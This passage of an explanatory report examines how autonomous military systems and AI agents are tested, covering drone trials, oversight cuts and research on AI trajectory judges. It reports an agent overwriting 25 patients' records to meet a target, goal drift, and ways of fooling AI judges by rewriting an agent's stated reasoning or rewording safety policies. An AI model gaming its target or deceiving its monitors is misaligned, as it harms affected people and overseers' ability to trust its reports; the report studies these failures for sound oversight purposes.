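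### At sea, in Alaska and in the desert

Public reports of field trials describe far fewer runs than are needed to support a statistical claim of battlefield reliability. The trials are useful mainly for the faults they reveal.

In July 2025, during a US Navy test off the coast of California, a drone boat stalled. While officials tried to fix a software glitch, a second drone boat hit its side and vaulted over its deck. Weeks earlier, a drone boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat ahead of it, throwing the captain into the sea. Reuters' *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025) cites a person with direct knowledge who blamed both accidents on software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and outside autonomy software. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology, then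 paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, one of the software suppliers.

These trials took place in real waves and used equipment from several companies, which a wartime fleet would also have to combine. Reuters mentions no jamming or opponent, so the boats ran into trouble with the easier part of their job, operating without enemy interference.

The Defense Innovation Unit added jamming to a four-day trial in Alaska in June 2025 to see whether cheap attack drones could find and hit targets with their navigation and communications disrupted. Defense News' *Jammed and Confused* reports that one drone repeatedly failed to find its target and crashed into a hill, and another flew past its target, hit the ground and burned. By the end both had hit something and were getting closer to their targets, but neither did well under jamming. C4ISRNET's *Pentagon unit seeks Ukraine-like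 conditions for drone testing* (2025) reports that most of the companies taking part, including makers of radios, were flying their systems outside a laboratory setting for the first time.

The official in charge, Trent Emeneker, said it was too early to separate the effects of jamming from those of software bugs. The electronic conditions resembled those of the war in Ukraine, but the companies knew what kind of interference to expect. Neither report describes an opponent who changed tactics between flights. Two Ukrainian firms in the same project did not take part because they were already flying their drones in combat.

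Some trials are hard to interpret because outsiders can't calculate the failure rate. In November 2025 a plane over Florida released one of Anduril's Altius drones to test whether it could take flight and conduct surveillance. The drone dived 8,000 feet into the ground, and a second Altius crashed in a separate test soon afterwards, according to OODA Loop's *US defense firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes*. Anduril replied that failures are an intentional part of testing and that the Altius had flown more than 2,000 hours. Reuters could not determine how many test flights had failed. Even 2,000 hours without a failure would support only a claim of less than one failure in about 670 hours.

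The US Army tested equipment in conditions closer to combat in July 2026, during ten days of exercises at Fort Irwin in the Mojave Desert. Nearly 10,000 troops from five countries tried out more than 90 technologies, ideas and formations against an American regiment that played the enemy and was free to choose its own tactics. Hürriyet Daily News' *10,000 troops test drones, AI in Mojave exercise* reports that lithium batteries performed poorly in temperatures of up to 50.5°C. One Shadow drone kept its link while the opposing force tried to jam it.

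In DefenseScoop's *More reach, more to carry, more to learn* (2026), soldiers said that some drones overheated and others lost contact over ridges. The drones often flew much shorter distances than their makers advertise, partly because they had to share the airspace. The Army kept the companies' technicians out of the training area, as a war probably would. But the operators had received little training, so the makers could not easily tell a malfunction from a user's mistake. Army evaluators compare soldiers' complaints with the systems' digital logs to find the cause of each problem. In August they had no results to share.

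The exercise tested batteries, radios and crews better than it tested autonomy. Soldiers identified targets by watching the video and decided themselves which to strike. They didn't make full use of the drones' autonomy or AI tools, according to a summary of Wall Street Journal reporting in Sky News Arabia's *تدريبات في الصحراء تكشف نقاط ضعف الأسلحة الأميركية الحديثة*. Military officials said data-sharing tools had cut by two thirds the time needed to plan missions and pass them on, but that figure doesn't measure the quality of the plans.

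The best-known success is the X-62A, a modified F-16 that AI software can fly. In December 2022 it made 12 test flights against simulated opponents, according to AFRL, the Air Force's research laboratory. In September 2023 it fought a real F-16 with a human pilot. The testers began with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to attacks, and finished with nose-to-nose passes in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour (DefenseScoop, 2024).

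This was an impressive result, achieved at real speed against a human opponent. But the planned duel left out missiles from the ground, jamming and the question of whether the other aircraft was an enemy. The team also made only 21 flights, according to Edwards Air Force Base, and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over the course of them. Even if 21 flights with identical software had all gone without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be about 13% per flight, and these flights tested a series of different versions. They are good evidence that AI can fly a fighter in close combat, but they weren't designed to measure how often it would fail.

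### Who checks the tests

In the United States, the armed services run most operational tests of their own weapons. A separate Pentagon office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, oversees these tests and reports to the Secretary of Defense and Congress. Congress created the office in 1983, after scandals over rifles that malfunctioned in Vietnam and an anti-aircraft gun that failed its tests.

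On May 27, 2025, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered large cuts to this office. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) justified them with an internal review that had found redundant and non-essential work that slowed the delivery of weapons. Hegseth estimated that the cuts would save $300 million a year. The office went from 126 civilian posts to 30. Only 106 of the original posts were filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026), so the cut in actual staff was somewhat smaller.

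*Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a Government Accountability Office (GAO) review of the results a year later, shows that civilian posts had recovered to 45 by January 2026. The number of programmes the testing office oversees fell from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025, partly because of cancellations and mergers. Dividing programmes by posts gives about two per post before the cuts, nearly six just after them and about four in January 2026. Some of the posts are administrative, so each person who assesses weapons covers more programmes than these averages suggest.

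GAO found that the changes had streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. The staff also lost access to test data for about two months when work on a support contract stopped. Breaking Defense reports that one gap in expertise was in electronic warfare. This is a particular problem for autonomous weapons, because jamming is the main reason for letting them act alone.

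Many new systems reach soldiers through a fast-track route outside the office's formal mandate, as Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) explains. In February 2026 the office oversaw 15 of about 110 fast-track efforts, according to a 2026 letter to Hegseth from Senator Warren's office. Staff told GAO they worried that the services could use this route to avoid some tests.

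Warren and Representative Donald Norcross wrote the letter to criticise the cuts, and they cite the fall to 30 posts but not the later recovery. Their complaint about secrecy is harder to rebut. By the end of July the office had removed all its unclassified annual reports from its website, as Terrill (2026) also reports in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*. Without such reports, outsiders may have no way to learn how many trials a weapon passed or what the trials did not cover.

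Specialist help with AI is scarce too. The Pentagon division that helps teach the department's principles for responsible AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February. Six of the ten project officials in GAO's October survey said their teams had identified risks in using the systems in operations, KJZZ reports.

The cuts mainly weaken the independent check on whether a trial resembles war. They do not necessarily reduce the number of trials the services carry out, but without that check, even 3,000 trials could leave out a battlefield condition such as smoke.

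### What simulation, staged fielding and combat can replace

Pentagon officials who want to move faster can reasonably reply that if an army can never run enough live trials, it should get its evidence from simulation, cautious early use and combat instead. Each of these can replace some trials, but they fill different gaps in the evidence.

A simulator can fly 3,000 missions overnight, but the resulting bound on the failure rate applies to the simulated world, as it does for the language models in simulated wars. If the simulator misrepresents 5% of combat situations, the worst-case failure rate is again 5.1%. After the first live flights of the AI-flown F-16, DARPA (2023) reported no major problems but some differences from the simulated results, which it considered normal. Live trials can measure how often the simulator is wrong. If it correctly predicts the outcomes of 30 varied flights,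 the 3/*n* rule limits its rate of wrong predictions to about 10% for flights of that kind, which is far too high to support a claimed failure rate of 1 in 1,000.

Simulation is much better at finding failures than at ruling them out. Software can try thousands of combinations of netting, smoke and jamming, and testers can then try the worst of them on a test range. In December 2025 GAO recommended that the Pentagon's test policies involve testers in planning from the start and require iterative testing with digital twins, which are detailed virtual copies of a system. The Pentagon fully accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one. According to Warren and Norcross, none of the 13 had led to changes by August 2026.

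Staged fielding seems the strongest of the three substitutes. An army could run targeting software alongside its analysts without showing them the output, then compare the two. At 20 cases a day, it would have 3,000 real cases after 150 days, with no risk to anyone. Someone would have to establish the right answer in each case, and the developer could not update the software in the meantime. Richard and colleagues argue that some evidence can be gathered only in service, so the decision to field an agent must be a continuing one, with an expiry date for old evidence and a named owner for the remaining uncertainty. Such a decision depends on monitoring after deployment, which some Pentagon projects may not have. The evidence from each stage also applies only to that stage, so a clean record on the open sea is weak evidence of reliability in a crowded harbour.

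Combat tests a system against an enemy who is really trying to win, which no test range can do. In October 2026 the leaders of Project Agincourt, the Pentagon's new effort to adopt autonomous systems faster, wrote in a letter that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" will decide which systems the Pentagon expands and which it cuts. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* also reports that the letter gives no start date for operational testing.

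Combat is still a poor place to discover how often a weapon makes rare mistakes. Commanders may never hear about a wrong strike by a drone that had lost its link, so the record will tend to overstate the weapon's reliability. The evidence also goes out of date quickly. Senior officers at Fort Irwin said that drone technology and tactics were changing almost daily. And a short run of successes is weak evidence that mistakes are rare enough. A weapon that hits the wrong target once in 100 attacks has a 60% chance of getting through its first 50 without a mistake. If the army buys thousands more because of those 50 successes, it can expect about 30 wrong strikes in the next 3,000 attacks.

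## Eight assumptions of military testing that AI agents weaken

Even 3,000 trials without a failure are evidence about a system in service only if it still behaves as it did in the trials. An AI agent may behave differently because it keeps building up a memory, choosing its own sources and gaining new tools after the trials end. To find out how much this matters, Richard and colleagues identified the assumptions behind established test methods.

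The researchers collected 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO ones. They counted a practice only if the document explained what testers examine, at what stage and against what criterion. They also interviewed a dozen people from weapons testing, procurement, AI evaluation and military AI policy. They derived eight assumptions about the system under test from the descriptions of the methods, and argue that AI agents weaken all eight.

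### Claims, evidence and the argument between them

An assurance case consists of a claim about a system, the evidence for it, and the argument that connects the two. Suppose a navy claims that an agent will show crews at least 95% of the vessels around their ships. Its evidence is 200 exercises in which the agent did so. In its argument, the navy has to explain why exercises with a freshly installed agent in home waters predict how the same agent will perform three months into a deployment off an enemy's coast.

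Richard and colleagues' main point is that agents damage the argument more than the claim or the evidence. The navy's claim is precise and its 200 exercises took place, so the programme can meet every formal requirement even if nobody has a good reason to expect the same result on deployment. If this is right, another 200 exercises of the same kind wouldn't help much, because they would add evidence without repairing the argument.

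The paper illustrates the assumptions with five invented scenarios. In the maritime scenario, an agent maintains a group of warships' shared picture of who is where. It combines data from radar, aircraft, submarine sensors and allied reports, requests more data where it finds gaps, and carries the picture over from one watch to the next. In the planning scenario, an agent drafts options for a campaign, remembers its earlier drafts, and delegates work on supplies, strikes and intelligence collection to three subagents.

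| Group | What testers assume | A method that relies on it |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiable | Behaviour falls into classes they can sample | Trying a few cases from each class |
| Specifiable | They know the inputs in advance | Checks against an interface specification |
| Specifiable | Connections to other systems stay fixed | Integration tests of one configuration |
| Stable | Repeated trials sample the same process | Averages and confidence limits |
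| Stable | Evidence holds until someone declares a change | Retesting after a software release |
| Stable | The objective stays the same | Pass marks set before the test |
| Composable | The parts predict the whole | Testing components first, then the assembly |
| Supervisable | A person can step in | Counting the operator as a safeguard |

### Behaviour, inputs and connections

Testers can't try every case, so they sort cases into classes and try a few from each. This works if the cases in a class behave alike. In a force-allocation scenario, an agent proposes two reassignments. One moves a maintenance unit between support areas. The other removes the unit screening the main attack an hour before the attack begins. A tester who sorted actions by type would put both under "reassign a unit" and might try only the first.

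The tester could add a class for screening units, but an agent assembles its actions as it goes, and the number of combinations grows quickly. With ten tools, there are 100 sequences of two calls and 10 billion of ten. Richard and colleagues think the lack of clear dividing lines in this space is a bigger problem than its size, since testers have always sampled from spaces too large to test in full.

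Testers also normally choose the inputs, but the maritime agent chooses many of its own. Suppose testers run the same exercise in calm and rough seas, and the agent finds fewer vessels in rough seas. The waves may have degraded the radar, or the agent may have reacted to them by relying on a worse source. The testers meant to change only the sea conditions, but they may have changed the agent's choice of source too. They also can't rely on the agent's account of what was missing, because it never sends a query about a gap it fails to notice.

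Integration tests cover a known list of connections. In a coalition scenario, an allied country's system joins the network with its own rules of engagement, secrecy rules and chain of authority. The tested list is then out of date, and so is the agreed division of responsibility, because the list also determined which country was responsible for what. The assumption of a known list is probably the easiest of the eight to restore, since software can block untested connections, but new allies then can't join the network quickly.

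### Repeated trials, old evidence and changing objectives

Two staffs who give the planning agent the same problem may get different plans even if neither makes a mistake, because small early differences carry through the later steps. Repeated trials are still informative, but testers have to report how widely the plans vary, and a single pass is weak evidence. Trials that influence one another also provide less evidence than the same number of independent trials. If the results of 100 trials have a pairwise correlation of 0.1, their average is only about as reliable as the average of nine independent trials.

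Testers usually repeat their work after a declared change, such as a software release, but the maritime agent can change without one as its memory accumulates. Suppose it infers on Monday that a distant contact is a fishing boat. By Thursday, several officers have inherited this inference, which appears unmarked in the picture beside things the sensors detected. The agent may also have stopped asking for data about the contact. Its software is still the version that passed the tests, so nothing prompts a retest. Wiping the memory at the end of each watch would restore the system that testers examined, but the navy bought the agent partly so that each new officer would inherit a complete picture.

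A tester has to know a system's objective to judge whether the system met it. In a scenario that spans several levels of command, the agent reorders priorities as events unfold. It may do so because of new intelligence or because it has misread the commander's intent, and the new list of priorities can look identical in both cases. Units further down then receive new tasks based on that list. Arike and colleagues could measure goal drift in their share-trading simulation because they had fixed the right goal in advance. In a campaign, the commander may want the goal to change, and Richard and colleagues found no standard criterion for distinguishing drift from sensible adaptation.

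### Assemblies and their supervisors

Engineers usually test components individually before testing how they interact. But the planning agent's three subagents can each pass their own tests and still produce plans that contradict one another. Staff officers used to have a chance to catch such contradictions when they reconciled their plans, but they lost it when the agent took over the reconciling.

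Some experiments support this worry. In tests by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), cited by Richard and colleagues, an attacker got unsafe output 43% of the time by combining two models that each complied less than 3% of the time alone. The figure doesn't carry over to a planning staff, which is not an attacker, but it shows that models can be safe separately and unsafe in combination. The obvious response is to test the whole assembly, but this is difficult. According to Kaliyev and Maryanskyy (2026), also cited by Richard and colleagues, seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents reported effects smaller than the variation between runs of the same system.

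The last assumption is that a person can step in when something goes wrong. In the force-allocation scenario, the agent proposes reassignments whenever a unit's status changes, so the officer has the most proposals to review, and the least time for each, when the fighting is heaviest. If the officer approves 99% of the proposals, the agent may be excellent or the officer may have stopped checking. Richard and colleagues suggest recording rejections and the reasons for them. Planting errors among the proposals would also help show whether the officer is still checking.

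### Why the final answer is not enough

A tester who sees only an agent's final answer can miss unsafe steps, as with the agent that overwrote 25 patients' records to meet its target. An agent that proposes a strike on a bridge without checking who uses it may produce the same plan as one that did check.

In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) tested this problem on a simulated customer-support desk, where a correct agent confirms that a customer is eligible before it issues a refund. Mohammadi planted single errors in correct runs, such as skipping that check. Four of the six kinds of error left the final reply to the customer unchanged. An AI judge that saw only the request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these faulty runs, depending on the kind of error, but it flagged the matching correct runs just as often, so its flags did not distinguish the two. When Mohammadi showed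 the same model every step and told it to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of 100 correct runs.

The step-by-step judge still caught only 18% of the replies to which Mohammadi had added an invented promise. A smaller model flagged 99% of all faulty runs, more than any other judge in the study, but it was useless because it also flagged every correct run. A buyer who looked only at the share of faults caught would have chosen that model.

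The models were small, the task was simple and the errors were planted, so the percentages may not hold in other settings. But the first result doesn't depend on these conditions, because a judge can't find a fault that leaves no trace in the material it sees.

### AI judges of trajectories

People can read trajectories too, but slowly. In *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), annotators labeled every step that agents took on 305 computer tasks, and each task took an annotator between 5 and 20 hours. At that rate, one person working 1,800 hours a year would need between 8 and 33 years to label 3,000 trials. Testers therefore have a strong reason to use AI judges.

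The accuracy of these judges depends on the question. Wang and colleagues compared GPT-5.6-Sol with people, using a score out of 100 that penalises both misses and false alarms. The model scored close to people on whether a step had completed a subgoal (94.3 against 97.6), but well below them on whether a step had made progress (74.7 against 94.1) and further below on whether the subgoal was feasible (61.9 against 91.6). People marked a subgoal as infeasible three times as often as the model did. A judge that overlooks infeasible subgoals might approve a plan to cross a river where there is no bridge.

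AI judges are also unreliable at reporting side effects, at least when they use older models. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad et al., 2025) tested 12 AI judges on 1,302 expert-reviewed trajectories of agents browsing the web. No judge did best on every set of tasks. When a judge based on GPT-4o mini reported an unwanted side effect, it was right about 7% of the time.

*Time to REFLECT* (2026) studied research agents, whose work is closer to a military staff's. The researchers planted a single failure in an agent's steps or its report, then asked judges, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, to score the original and altered versions separately. Even the best judges scored the original higher in less than 55% of cases. Equal scores counted against the judges, so many of them may not have noticed the difference.

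A judge's verdict can also depend on the wording of the safety policy. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) kept the trajectories the same and reworded the policy without changing its meaning, for example by moving its exceptions to the front. Rewording reversed up to 9.1 percentage points more verdicts than repeating the original question did. GPT-5.6-Sol showed no such increase, though 31% of the reversals that did occur were on clear cases with an equivalent policy. With a less stable judge, a contractor might be able to improve an agent's safety score by rewording the policy.

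Judges do much better with explicit criteria. In *iPrefBench* (2026), a judge given such criteria agreed with human annotators on 97% of its verdicts about whether phone agents had completed their tasks, in a sample of 100 trajectories. But testers can write these criteria only if they can specify good behaviour in advance, which is one of the assumptions that agents weaken.

An enemy could also target the AI judge. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment by Khalifa and colleagues (2026) in which rewriting an agent's stated reasoning, but not its actions, made judges approve more failed runs. They conclude that AI judges are better suited to exploring and sorting trajectories than to certifying a system. None of these tests includes the newest models, which may judge better, but an army would still have to validate a new judge on its own trajectories before relying on it.

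### Claims that testers can still support

Richard and colleagues conclude that the published methods can't support a broad claim such as "the planning agent is reliable". They think testers could support several narrower claims as the methods mature.

Limiting the mission can narrow a claim. The developer of a self-driving car declares the roads, weather and speeds for which the car is designed, then tests it under those conditions. A navy could similarly declare that the maritime agent only advises, works only on the open sea and uses only a listed set of sensors. Testers would then have a defined set of conditions to sample. Richard and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with cars is imperfect, because an enemy may try to push the agent beyond its declared conditions.

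Within those limits, testers can check each trajectory against rules about the order of events, such as "no strike option before a check for civilians". The agent may take any route and word its plan in any way, as long as the log shows the check before the strike option. But good rules are hard to write. Mohammadi's automatic checker caught every error of four kinds and none of the other two kinds. Adding a rule about the required order of tools caught all 50 errors of one missing kind, but it also flagged 27 of 47 runs by a real agent that the original rules had passed. An order that suits a scripted agent may be too strict for one that chooses its own steps.

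Testers can make stronger claims about rules that separate software enforces before an action takes effect. When the agent tries to use a tool, the software checks the request against the rule and blocks the request if it breaks the rule. For example, the maritime agent might need an officer's authorisation before it tells a submarine to use active sonar, which would give away the submarine's position. Engineers can verify such a rule mathematically before deployment, so the software only has to make a quick comparison for each action. They can't do this for a vague goal like "support the commander's intent". Such rules also depend on their data, since a ban on strikes near hospitals protects only the hospitals on the list.

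The remaining claim is about how much the agent varies. Testers run it many times on the same task, with the same model version, tools and starting memory, and record how far the trajectories differ. They have to do this task by task, because an average doesn't show how failures are spread across tasks. An agent that succeeds in 90% of its runs on ten planning problems may fail one run in ten on every problem, or it may fail every run on one problem, which could be the one a commander faces.

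Testers might then defensibly claim that in 300 runs on the open sea, with the listed sensors and an empty memory, the maritime agent never activated sonar without authorisation and missed between two and five vessels per run. A captain would want to know much more, but someone else could check this claim.

### Evidence with an expiry date

Even this claim applies to an agent with an empty memory, and the agent's memory starts to fill on the first day of service. Richard and colleagues therefore want the evidence to expire, and they look at how other industries handle systems that change or age. Nuclear plants have safety reviews at set intervals. US medical device makers can agree with the regulator in advance on a limited range of modifications, so that only changes outside that range require a new approval.

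Neither arrangement fits an agent that changes between reviews without a declared modification, so the paper also suggests that changes in the agent's behaviour should trigger retesting. The navy would keep a frozen copy of the agent that passed, including its original memory, and occasionally give it and the agent in use the same sample of live inputs. If their answers differed by more than the normal variation between runs, the old evidence would expire and testers would examine the agent again.

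A difference between the agent in service and its frozen copy wouldn't by itself show that the agent had got worse. After a month at sea, the agent may have learned that a certain enemy ship sends a false identity signal, and the frozen copy wouldn't have that information. Someone would still have to find out which was right. But comparing the agent with a frozen copy can reveal a slow decline that a monitor comparing each week with the week before could miss. A decline of one percentage point a week would add up to 26 points in six months.

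Adding an agent to a group should also end the whole group's approval. Richard and colleagues take this rule from Reid and colleagues (2025), who argue that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents".

The hardest practical problem is deciding what to do when the evidence expires. A warship in a conflict can't wait for a new round of tests, and a captain who has relied on the agent's picture for weeks won't want to switch the agent off. An expiry rule therefore needs a fallback, such as limiting the agent to functions whose evidence is still valid. It also needs a threshold for how much change should trigger retesting or withdrawal, which Richard and colleagues list as an open problem. The threshold has to be high enough that crews don't learn to ignore it, but low enough that it sometimes takes effect.

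The Pentagon has taken some steps towards testing in service. According to its *2025 Annual Report*, the Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, plans to draw on data from early versions of systems in operational use and to build diagnostics into software. ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek Proposals for AI Evaluation Harness & Benchmark Framework* reports that the Defense Innovation Unit has also asked companies for a system that can test agents in a simulated environment and monitor them continuously. But someone would have to analyse the results, and the test office was already short of staff after the 2025 cuts.

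### The testers' view and the limits of the study

No test office appears to have publicly replied to the paper, but the Department of Defense's developmental testers had already described many of the problems it identifies. Their *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), published 18 months before the paper, says that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, and that unpredictable outputs, opaque models and rapid updates make it hard to generalise from particular tests. It recommends involving testers from the start of development and supplementing physical tests with mathematical proof.

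In *Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems*, Pomales and Charnetzki (2025) likewise urge the department to treat testing as a process, not a single event, and to begin it early in a system's life. At ITEA's *AI in Test & Evaluation Forum*, a professional meeting in March 2026, the technical director of the Pentagon's operational test office led a panel on the "fundamental rethink" of traditional processes that AI and other changes require.

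Testers could therefore fairly object that few of them still hold the eight assumptions in their simple form. But the February 2025 guidebook leaves generative AI to later editions, so it has little specific guidance on agents built on language models. The Department of Defense published a separate volume, the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook*, in September 2025.

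Richard and colleagues used only public documents, and they accept that classified programmes may already address some of the gaps. Formal guidance also leaves out much of what experienced testers do. The interviews could have corrected for this, but the researchers chose the dozen participants through personal contacts. Many of the remedies come from recent papers on civilian agents, and nobody has tried them in a military headquarters.

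A more serious limitation is that the paper doesn't measure how much each assumption weakens. The researchers inferred the weakening from descriptions of agents and test methods. They didn't test an agent and then compare the results with its later behaviour. A false assumption may do little harm. If the maritime agent misses 4% of vessels when it is new and 4.2% after three months, the navy can still rely on the original test results, but if it misses 15%, those results are misleading. The laboratory results on stored errors and inherited goals suggest that the change could be large for some agents, though those experiments involved other kinds of tasks. A navy could measure the change in its own agent by repeating the acceptance test on a copy with three months of memory.

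The paper also doesn't assess methods for the eighth assumption, supervision, the one closest to human control. Richard and colleagues point out that studying supervision requires experiments on people, and that nobody can tell whether an officer trusts an agent too much until someone has measured the agent's reliability. The second point seems right, and it makes the problem harder than the existing experiments suggest. An agent's reliability may change during a deployment, so an officer who learned in training to accept the agent's picture of the situation could be right to do so in the first week and wrong in the tenth. The adviser's reliability stayed constant in the experiments with West Point cadets and with the simulated drone mission, so they can't show whether a supervisor would notice such a change.

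## What combat use in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran has shown

In a war, a system's reliability can change from week to week while soldiers depend on it. Armies keep secret most of what they learn from this, and the public evidence covers two different situations. In Ukraine, some drones attack without a radio link to an operator. In Gaza and Iran, people approved the strikes, but software helped produce targets so quickly that critics doubt anyone checked them properly.

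### How jamming led to onboard targeting

Pilots steer most small attack drones in Ukraine by live video from the drone's camera. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, based on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and arms makers, describes how the link between pilot and drone fails. Portable jammers block signals within 200 to 300 metres of a valuable vehicle or position, so a pilot can lose the drone in the last seconds of its flight. Hills and buildings also block the signal. Even a working link can lag by two or three seconds, and in that time a truck doing 60 km/h travels 33 to 50 metres.

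Both armies tried connecting pilots to their drones with fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming can't affect. But the cable adds weight, and by October 2025 countermeasures were already in development, according to War Room (2025), the US Army War College's online journal.

The other response to jamming was last-mile guidance. The pilot flies the drone until the target is visible, confirms it and flips a switch. An onboard computer then steers the drone into the target. CSIS reports that recognition software now works at an average of 1 km in combat, up from 300 metres, so the pilot can lock on from outside the jammer's range. A person still chooses the target, but may be unable to call off the attack after that.

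Russia builds a simpler version into its cheap, mass-produced Molniya drones, according to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*. After the operator picks a target, the software follows it as a moving shape that stands out from the background. The software can't distinguish a tank from a bus, so it could presumably mix up two vehicles that pass close together.

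Last-mile guidance doesn't help when jamming covers so wide an area that the pilot never sees the target. The drone can then attack a moving or unmapped target only if software finds it. Gwara Media (2026) reports that Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio specialist known as "Flash", expects jamming to cover all of Russia eventually. Ukraine's long-range drones would then have to navigate by camera, and an operator could send one in a given direction to look for the first warehouse.

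The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law plans to add autonomy in stages. It already sells a guidance module for $50 to $100. Later versions are meant to drop bombs, recognise targets automatically, navigate without GPS, and take off and land alone. Automatic recognition could remove the pilot's choice of target, even though each stage looks like a modest upgrade.

In its March 2025 report on Ukraine, CSIS found no full autonomy on the battlefield. The Institute for the Study of War also wrote that year that drones generally still needed an operator to identify targets. By April 2026 CSIS had concluded that Russia had "likely" fielded a fully autonomous drone, the V2U. The best evidence is the hardware in the V2Us that Ukraine intercepted. Those from June and July 2025 contained mobile-data modems, through which an operator could have reached them. Those from October and November had no modem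 or other means of communication.

CSIS also reports that in May 2025, seven V2Us reportedly left their planned mission after detecting a concentration of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked together. CSIS treats this as a group of drones choosing its own targets. But V2Us still carried modems in the following two months, so an operator may have redirected them. If nobody did, the drones departed from the mission people had given them, which is much more serious than attacking without supervision.

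Video of an attack doesn't establish whether a person or AI was in control. ZALA Aero, the maker of Russia's Lancet attack drone, says the Lancet has hit fast Ukrainian sea drones, apparently with the help of AI. Ukrainian specialists who examined the available footage told CSIS that the flight path looked more like a human pilot's.

### Ten drones near Bakhmut

In June 2026 New Scientist reported that autonomous drones had killed Russian soldiers two years earlier. The claim comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who owns a Ukrainian drone company. He said ten quadcopters flew to the front line near Bakhmut in what he called "Terminator Mode", to attack everything they found. In AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*, he says the drones had no communications link and sent back no video. According to the summary site AI Directory, piloted drones later checked the area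 and found "a couple" of dead Russian soldiers, and the team concluded that the autonomous drones had killed them.

Other outlets reported the killings with more certainty as they repeated the story, but all of them relied on the same interview. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test, as Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) points out. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* nevertheless presents the killings as fact in its headline. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) says that the manufacturer had "confirmed" them and gives the number of dead as two. By November, Castellanos-Jankiewicz's *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (2026) gave the number as "at least two".

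Kokhanovskyy is well placed to know how the team set up the drones, though he has a commercial interest in their reputation. He has much less evidence of what they did. Without video, the team could only infer the cause of death from the bodies, and soldiers near Bakhmut could also have died from artillery, mines or other drones. Nobody can say what the software took for a target, or whether it would have recognised a soldier trying to surrender. His boast that everything the drones see will be killed describes what they were supposed to do. Even if they did cause a couple of deaths, that would not explain what happened to most of the ten drones.

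By Kokhanovskyy's account, people decided before launch that nobody would supervise the attack, so jamming did not take control away from the team. His company hasn't repeated the test. A Ukrainian commander told New Scientist that his unit uses only semi-autonomous tools. Kokhanovskyy is now building a battery of 64 interceptor drones that needs people only for the last step, according to Small Wars Journal (2026).

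### The gas station in Zaporizhzhia

On July 6, 2026, a Russian drone exploded near a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises a New York Times investigation based on information from Ukrainian officials, drone experts and forensic investigators. In their account, operators programmed the drone to fly to the gas station, where its software would pick the final target from the types of object it had learned to recognise, such as propane tanks. The drone failed to get around a building and exploded nearby without reaching the tanks, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*.

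| Evidence from the drones in these attacks | Who supplied it | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| No antenna for an operator's commands | Ukrainian investigators | Nobody steered them by radio |
| No radio signals from a group of about six | Ukrainian investigators | They sent no video to an operator |
| An Nvidia Jetson Orin computer | Ukrainian officials, with Nvidia confirming the model from photographs | They could run recognition software |
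| Stored images of the terrain | Ukrainian experts | They could follow a route by camera |
| Code listing types of target | Ukrainian experts | They could search for those types |

The missing antennas and the radio silence are strong evidence that nobody was steering. TechRadar's *Autonomous AI Russian 'Molniya' drone could be using the Nvidia Jetson Orin* describes another recovered Molniya with only a camera and a computer on board, so the design doesn't seem to be a one-off. However, the two wrecks that officials showed reporters came from other drones. Meduza notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians does not appear in the article, so readers have only the officials' word that it was built the same way.

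The evidence that software chose the final target is weaker. A drone with stored terrain images could also fly to a fixed point and explode there. The code shows that the drones could select a target by type, but confirming that this one did would require a record of what its camera recognised. The point of impact doesn't settle the question, because the drone hit neither the tanks nor anything else on its reported list. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the strike the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians. That seems fair if "autonomous" means that no operator could intervene.

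Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that it is hard to assign legal intent for the deaths because the drone's operators chose a category of target, not a victim. But the operators also chose a gas station in a city. The software's failure affected where the drone exploded, but the order itself endangered civilians, because even if the software had worked perfectly, the drone would have hit propane tanks close to the same people.

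The attacks on Kharkiv that spring raise the same problem. The mayor, Ihor Terekhov, said that Russia had made 15 drone attacks on 11 gas stations in a week, and that some drones had fallen nearby without exploding (Gwara Media, 2026). He also said that the drones were V2Us programmed to target gas stations (RBC-Ukraine, *Russia deliberately strikes gas stations in Ukraine's Kharkiv, mayor says*, 2026). If he is right, most of the drones did roughly what people intended, and more accurate software would have made the attacks worse.

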